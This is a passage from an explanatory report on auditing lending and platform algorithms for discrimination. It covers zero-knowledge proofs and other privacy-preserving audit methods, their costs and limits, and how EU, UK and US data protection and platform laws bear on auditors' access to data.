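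### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The lender could use one to prove that its algorithm has a selection-rate gap below 5 points on a given set of applicants, while keeping the algorithm secret.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the algorithm. The code reveals nothing about the algorithm and, for practical purposes, matches no other. The lender then runs the algorithm on the test applicants and produces a proof that the committed algorithm gives the claimed result. The auditor's software checks the proof. Later, the lender can attach a similar proof to each decision, so applicants can confirm the decision came from the algorithm that passed the audit.

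The auditor doesn't have to trust the lender's arithmetic, a chip manufacturer or a helper. Zhang and Dong (2025) show in *FairZK* that the method can handle fairly large models, by producing a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. Their system calculates fairness from the model's parameters and some summary information about its inputs, without using a particular dataset, so the certificate is only as relevant as that summary.

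A proof about a model's results on one set of test cases is weak evidence of how it treats other people unless the test was fair. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine cryptographic certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to certifying models that behave differently in use.

Their remedy is to have the lender commit to its algorithm before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random from the population that the algorithm will serve. The lender then proves its result on those cases. Because the cases are independent of both the algorithm and its training data, ordinary sampling theory applies. Once the lender has seen the cases, the auditor can't safely use them to test a later algorithm.

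Luck and colleagues calculate how many cases this takes when the auditor is testing accuracy. Suppose the algorithm is allowed to be wrong about at most 10% of people, and the auditor passes it if it is wrong about no more than 12% of 10,000 fresh cases. An algorithm that meets the 10% limit will then fail less than one time in 1,000, and one that is wrong about more than 14% of people will pass less than one time in 1,000. Halving these two-point margins takes 40,000 cases.

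The lender receives 10,000 applications a year. If it committed to its algorithm in January and the auditor tested that algorithm on the roughly 830 people who applied in February, the margin of error on the gap would be 8.4 points. To reduce the margin to the usual 2.4 points, the auditor would have to keep testing the same algorithm for a year or find suitable applicants elsewhere.

### When the computation is right and the records are wrong

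All of these methods can correctly compute a result for the wrong set of people. Suppose again that the lender leaves out 300 rejected applications from group B. The secret-sharing calculation would correctly find 900 approvals among 1,700 people. An enclave would issue a valid fingerprint for the program that counted them, and a zero-knowledge proof of the result would pass every check. The gap would appear to be 7 points instead of 15.

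Cryptography can't show that a file is complete, so the auditor still needs an independent total and a sample that the lender didn't choose. Splitting the data between two bodies can help reveal missing records. In He and colleagues' design, each candidate goes from the company's website to a third party's page, which creates an entry for them even if they decline to answer. If a lender used this design and the third party had 10,000 entries but the lender's file had 9,700, the auditor would know that records were missing.

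The lender can also publish a commitment to each record before the audit, so that an applicant with a decision letter can check that their own record is included and correct. A commitment to the algorithm guards against unannounced changes. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which Facebook changed its algorithm without telling the researchers.

### Is it worth the cost?

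The computing itself is cheap:

| System | Task | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation at InfoJobs | Fairness measures for 1.78 million applications | about 46 minutes |
| Enclave trial by the UK institute and Anthropic | Running the evaluation on a small language model | under 2 hours |
| *FairZK* | Proof for a model with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

Trask and colleagues estimate that using the enclave in the Gemini pilot required less than 5% extra computation, based on a figure from the chipmaker Nvidia. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. InfoJobs needed about five months of a data scientist's time, with help from other staff. Much of that time went on joining databases and designing a dashboard. PySyft is free, but when the UK government published its case study, organisations still needed OpenMined's help to use it on private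 data.

Such a project would be hard to justify for a single audit of the lender's selection-rate gap when the lender has everyone's race on file. Four counts with a little noise added would give nearly the same result in an afternoon. Multiparty computation or an enclave makes more sense when different bodies hold the decisions and the group labels, or when a regulator wants the same check every month. A secure environment is the natural choice when the auditor needs to look for causes or errors in individual records.

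### Who decides which questions the auditor may ask?

Beers and Toner observe that in OpenMined's deployments, the organisation could refuse any question. A company that designs the interface can also rule out questions in advance. The UK government's case study warns that a company may support only the audits it finds acceptable and turn down others because of the cost of adding them.

If the lender sets the privacy budget, it can effectively refuse a query while appearing to answer it. For example, it could allow ε = 0.001 for the main table. The noise on group B's approvals would then have a standard deviation of about 1,400, more than the 900 approvals themselves, so the result would be worthless to the auditor.

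The organisation can also learn what an auditor is looking for from the questions asked. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public advertisement library for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was. A lender that reviews an auditor's code could similarly prepare for the comparisons it knows the auditor will make.

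The software can't determine who has the final say. Beers and Toner want legislation to require cooperation with important research, and cite a proposed US law that would require social media companies to share data with projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. In the lender's case, a regulator could approve the list of questions and set the privacy budget. The lender could still object that a particular output would expose someone, but it would have to explain why, and the auditor could publish a list of everything the lender refused.

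### Can the auditor stay independent?

Strictly speaking, an auditor who signs the lender's access agreement is no longer a third party. The agreement may do no harm if it covers only confidentiality, but it matters much more if the lender pays the auditor, chooses the questions or can delay publication. Signing with a regulator or a statistics office instead avoids the problem. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) discusses a compromise, the "cooperative audit", in which a platform gives the auditor special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence.

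Supporters of remote queries argue that they make auditors more independent, because technical controls replace some of the legal ones. OpenMined reports that its pilot removed the researchers' legal liability, since they never saw the underlying data. This helps a journalist or a small charity that couldn't afford a lawsuit. But the evidence comes mostly from OpenMined, which developed the software. Four people wrote the technical report on the pilot, and Wagh and colleagues' paper lists all four as members of OpenMined.

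Access that depends on the organisation's cooperation can also end without warning. Zaccour and colleagues give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that stopped investigating Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta. An auditor who works through the lender's system should also collect some evidence that the lender can't withdraw, such as decision letters from applicants.

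## Does data protection law justify withholding audit data?

Organisations that turn down auditors often cite data protection law. The lender could argue like this:

1. An audit for discrimination needs personal data, some of it sensitive.
2. Sharing that data puts applicants at risk.
3. The law allows the lender to share only what is necessary.
4. Reduced data, such as totals or synthetic records, is enough for an audit.
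5. Therefore the lender may share only reduced data.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but whether reduced data is enough for an audit is a statistical question that no statute can settle.

Audits need personal data, because someone has to match each applicant's group to the lender's decision. The lender can do this itself and give the auditor only four totals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to sex or age. A lender that refuses to share data for an audit by sex therefore usually can't rely on those stricter rules.

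### What the risk justifies

In the best-known case for caution, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on US election campaigns. He collected the data through a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, and it later estimated that the quiz had reached the data of up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never used it. When Facebook found out in 2015, it told Kogan and the consultancy to delete the data and accepted their written assurances that they had.

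An organisation can fairly conclude from this that a university post doesn't guarantee that someone will use data only for research, and that data is hard to get back once shared. Platforms responded by vetting researchers more strictly and working mainly with a few selected academics, mostly from the United States (Scott and Seiling, 2025, *In Critical Condition*).

But the case supports controlling access rather than reducing data. Kogan used the access that Facebook gave to ordinary app developers, and no regulator had approved a research plan. He couldn't have copied the records out of a secure research environment, an option the lender's argument leaves out.

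Facebook later cited privacy when it disabled the accounts of the New York University ad researchers on 3 August 2021. Their browser extension recorded the political ads that volunteers saw and why Facebook had shown them. Facebook said the extension collected data about people who hadn't consented, and later explained that it meant advertisers. The browser maker Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and reported that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

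Facebook also said that it was following its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order was part of the settlement that followed Cambridge Analytica. Two days after Facebook gave this reason, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and pointed out that the order didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter didn't oblige Facebook to readmit the team, but it meant that Facebook could no longer use the order as an excuse for excluding them.

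An organisation that refuses to share audit data may be acting out of caution rather than bad faith. A company that breaches the GDPR's basic principles can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while a lender that refuses an outside auditor usually risks no penalty. Its lawyers will therefore tend to advise refusal even when sharing would be lawful.

### Necessary for what?

The GDPR's minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Data isn't adequate if the auditor can't use it to answer the audit's question, though lawyers who advise against sharing tend to stress the word "limited".

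The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the board issued for consultation in April, set out an order of preference. Researchers should use anonymous data if it can fulfil their purpose, and pseudonymised data if it can't. They may use data that directly identifies people only when this is strictly necessary and proportionate. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice similarly asked whether less intrusive means could achieve the aim just as effectively.

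Whether data protection law justifies withholding data depends on what the auditor wants to know. To measure the lender's 15-point gap in approval rates, the auditor needs only four counts with a little noise added, so the lender would be right to refuse a request for names and addresses. To find out whether the gap comes from incomes, postcodes or something else, the auditor needs individual records rather than counts. An auditor who suspects that the lender has left out rejected applicants needs to trace particular applications, which anonymous records don't allow.

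Even the number of records necessary for an audit depends on what the auditor is testing. An auditor who asks only whether group B does worse needs about 340, as calculated earlier. An auditor who wants to show that the disparate impact ratio is below 0.8 needs about 3,500 for even a 50% chance of doing so. A lender that supplied only 340 records for the second audit would therefore be wrong to call them sufficient.

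Evidence about reduced data is therefore legally relevant. Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records often hid large gaps, which is a reason to doubt that such records can fulfil an audit's purpose. Their results do support accepting noisy totals for simple comparisons. The EDPB wants researchers to decide which form of data they need when they draw up their plan. An auditor should do the same, stating the comparisons, the smallest gap that matters and the number of records needed to find it. The lender would then have to say which part of that calculation is wrong.

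Data protection law can't justify withholding everything. Truly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR, although the lender needs a lawful basis for producing them. If the lender refuses to share even four large counts, its reason probably isn't data protection.

### The GDPR permits research but rarely compels sharing

Several GDPR rules favour research. An organisation that collected data for one purpose can usually reuse it for scientific research without showing that the two purposes are compatible. It still needs a lawful basis, which can be a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board accepts that genuine research can weigh significantly in favour of the organisation's interest.

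Data on race and other special categories needs a further justification. An EU or national law may authorise the research, the people concerned may give explicit consent, or they may have already made the information public themselves.

Not every auditor counts as a researcher. The EDPB lists six factors: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. Work that meets all six is presumed to be research, and auditors whose work doesn't must justify calling it research. One of the board's examples is a start-up and a university that jointly study bias in generative AI. A newsroom might meet most of the factors but lack the academic or scientific qualifications the board expects. Journalists can instead rely on exemptions for journalism, which vary by country.

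These rules remove legal obstacles for a lender that is willing to share its data, but none of them gives an auditor a right to that data, so a lender can lawfully refuse.

### A right of access to the largest platforms

The EU has created such a right for research on the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the list grew in August 2026 to include ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) opens two routes for people who study "systemic risks", which include discrimination:

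| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments and likes that anyone can see | What each user saw, results of product tests, moderation records |
| Who can apply | A wide range of non-commercial researchers | Researchers who belong to a research organisation |
| Who vets the researchers | The platform | A national regulator |

An audit of group disparities will usually need the non-public route. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, lays down the procedure:

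1. The researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They describe the data, explain why they need it, and propose ways to protect it. They also declare their funding and their independence from commercial interests, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to send the platform a formal request. It normally has 80 working days.
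3. The coordinator also decides how the platform must give access. It may order a transfer of the data, for example, or require a secure environment. Its choice has to protect the data and still let the researchers reach their objectives.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create significant security or confidentiality problems. Commercial concerns may affect the form of access but aren't an automatic ground for refusal.
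5. If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

Under this procedure, a public body, rather than the organisation under audit, judges whether the data is necessary. Researchers still have to make their case. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, asks that the data be limited in scope and both necessary and proportionate to the research. The public body can then choose a secure environment with intact records where a platform might have offered only totals.

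The regulation also lets researchers request data available elsewhere if they can show that the other source is unreliable. Bekavac and Mayer found that about half of the Instagram posts in their study were missing from Meta's research interface, and evidence like this could support such a request. Platforms must supply codebooks and records of changes along with the data. They can't restrict the researchers' software or make researchers delete data unless the coordinator's request includes that condition.

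The European Commission considers that Article 40 puts platforms under a legal obligation, which gives them a lawful basis under the GDPR for handing over personal data. It also considers that the regulation meets the GDPR's conditions for special categories of data. If that's right, a platform can't refuse a formal request on the grounds that the GDPR forbids it to comply. The researchers need their own lawful basis, and the coordinator checks that they have identified one.

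Europe's privacy regulators haven't yet given detailed guidance on researchers' access to data under Article 40. On 17 September 2026 they adopted the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines cover subjects including advertising, recommendations and the protection of children, but have no section on Article 40. Respondents to the consultation had pointed out the gap, and the EDPB replied that it would address researchers' access separately. Until it does, a cautious platform can still claim uncertainty about details such as how far to pseudonymise users' records.

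The right is also of limited use in disparity audits. A platform that has never recorded its users' race can truthfully say the data doesn't exist. The lender isn't a very large online platform, so its auditors can't use Article 40.

### The AI Act's exception for bias detection

The lender does fall under the EU's AI Act, which treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 widened the Act's permission to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The original rule covered only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or sell them under their own name. The new Article 4a also covers organisations that use such systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the rule was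 widened because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in tools outside the high-risk category.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full text. An organisation may use the data only when strictly necessary, and the conditions include these:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
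- The organisation pseudonymises the data, secures it and controls who sees it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

The condition about synthetic and anonymised data counts against the lender's argument. Article 4a allows an organisation to use real data on race only if it has reason to think that synthetic or anonymised data would fail, so the drafters must have accepted that such data may not always be enough. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the strict necessity test, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps it.

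The Article 4a exception helps internal audits far more than outside ones, however, because it bars other parties from accessing the data. A lender that collects applicants' race under the exception can use it to examine its own algorithm but can't pass the labelled records to a university or newsroom. The lender could probably still publish its results as group totals, because large anonymous totals aren't personal data. It could also share records it holds on another basis, such as applicants' explicit consent to an outside audit.

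The duty to delete can also prevent auditors from checking a lender's claims. Suppose the lender finds its 15-point gap, changes the algorithm, announces that the gap has gone and deletes the race labels. An auditor who arrives a month later can't check the size of the original gap or whether it has gone. The lender should at least keep the counts by group and decision from before and after the change, along with the code that produced them.

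### Britain

The UK kept the GDPR's main principles after leaving the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, provided they don't use it to make decisions about particular people. A British lender can therefore measure differences in how it treats these groups, but an outsider has no general right to measure them.

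For online platforms, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government power to create a system of researcher access. Scott and Seiling expected it to start in 2027 at the earliest. In September 2026 an expert taskforce recommended how to improve matters, and Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, summarises its three proposals:

- Clearer legal guidance for researchers who collect public web pages automatically.
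- Better and more uniform ways for people to donate their own data.
- A new body, set up by law, to approve researchers and manage secure access.

The taskforce considers the new body its most significant proposal. Researchers and platforms would both deal with an independent organisation instead of negotiating with each other. That would address much of the worry that Cambridge Analytica raised, since someone other than the platform would check who the researchers are and control what leaves the system. Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* for acting soon, because governments are pressing platforms to adopt new protections for teenagers and, without data, nobody outside the companies can establish whether those protections work.

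The proposals cover only social media. A similar body could hold data on lenders' decisions and applicants' race for audits, but the taskforce wasn't asked to consider that.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so the rules depend on the type of data. For example, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, but for mortgages the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to ask and to report the answers. The government publishes records of individual mortgage applications without names, and Chen and colleagues used these to test race proxies. Auditors have no such records for car loans or credit cards.

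US government agencies have worked under data minimisation rules for decades. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how they share personal records, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to get approval before collecting new information from the public. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial groups equally. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the limits on collecting and sharing data made these assessments difficult, because agencies often lacked information on race.

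In the tax-audit study described earlier, a large racial disparity arose even though the Internal Revenue Service lacked data on race, and without that data researchers could only estimate the disparity's size. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so agencies now have less reason to look for such disparities, while the two statutes still restrict the data.

Minimisation may still have been right in these examples, because a government that holds everyone's race in a central file could misuse it. But before an agency decides not to collect or share such data, it should consider the disparities that nobody will be able to measure without it.

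### How platforms interpret "data"

A right to data is worth little if the organisation can decide what counts as data, and neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the term. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined how platforms have interpreted it, using ten submissions to a 2024 consultation and the catalogues of available data that platforms began publishing in November 2025. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines then on the list.

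Annabell concludes that platforms narrow "data" to aggregated, anonymised and numerical datasets that they have defined in advance. They don't all do so in the same way:

| Company | Position or practice |
|---|---|
| Amazon and Booking.com | "Data" should mean only raw numerical datasets |
| X | Objected to giving access to raw data |
| Meta | Platforms shouldn't have to create new data |
| Meta and Google | Catalogues link to existing datasets and interfaces |
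| Zalando | Catalogue offers the widest range, including product tests and moderation documents |

Annabell mainly worries that these definitions exclude qualitative research, such as close study of a company's internal documents. For a disparity audit, the preference for aggregated data is the greater danger, because it makes reduced data sufficient by definition. If "data" means totals, an auditor who asks for individual records seems to be asking for something outside the law. Amazon and Booking.com's definition would do less harm here, since such an audit needs raw numerical records.

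Meta's objection to creating new data has some merit, because a platform can reasonably refuse to build a system that records its users' race. The objection is weaker if the platform already holds the relevant records and would only have to join two tables.

Researchers can cite the delegated regulation against the narrow reading. It doesn't require catalogues to be complete, and it lets researchers request data that isn't in them. Its examples include each user's exposure to content and the results of product tests. Many studies would fail if a platform reduced either to a few totals.

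### Enforcement so far

The Commission has acted mainly on public data, where the platforms vet researchers themselves. Scott and Seiling describe how much the vetting differs between platforms. X's application form had 11 required fields, while Meta's had 53 questions. Some platforms took more than 200 days to reply. YouTube's terms barred researchers from drawing conclusions about its usage or revenue. TikTok's terms restricted the disclosure of aggregated data, which would make it hard to publish a gap in selection rates.

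In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the rules on researchers' access to data. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission found burdensome procedures often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. By then the Commission had issued such preliminary findings to four platforms, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*.

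TikTok responded with a version of the lender's argument, saying that easing its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR, and urged regulators to clarify how to reconcile the two. The request is fair, since the EDPB has yet to publish its guidance on Article 40. But the preliminary findings concern public data, and a conflict with privacy law doesn't explain why researchers should receive incomplete sets of posts that anyone can view. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* notes that the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover if it confirms its findings, so platforms, unlike lenders, can now lose more money by refusing access than by granting it.

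X became the first company to face a penalty in December 2025, when the Commission fined it €120 million for several breaches, including obstacles to researchers' access to public data. In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). Researchers should therefore be able to judge the results from January 2027.

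Meta's case has moved more slowly on researchers' access to data. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding, but its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, describes only changes to how users report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions.
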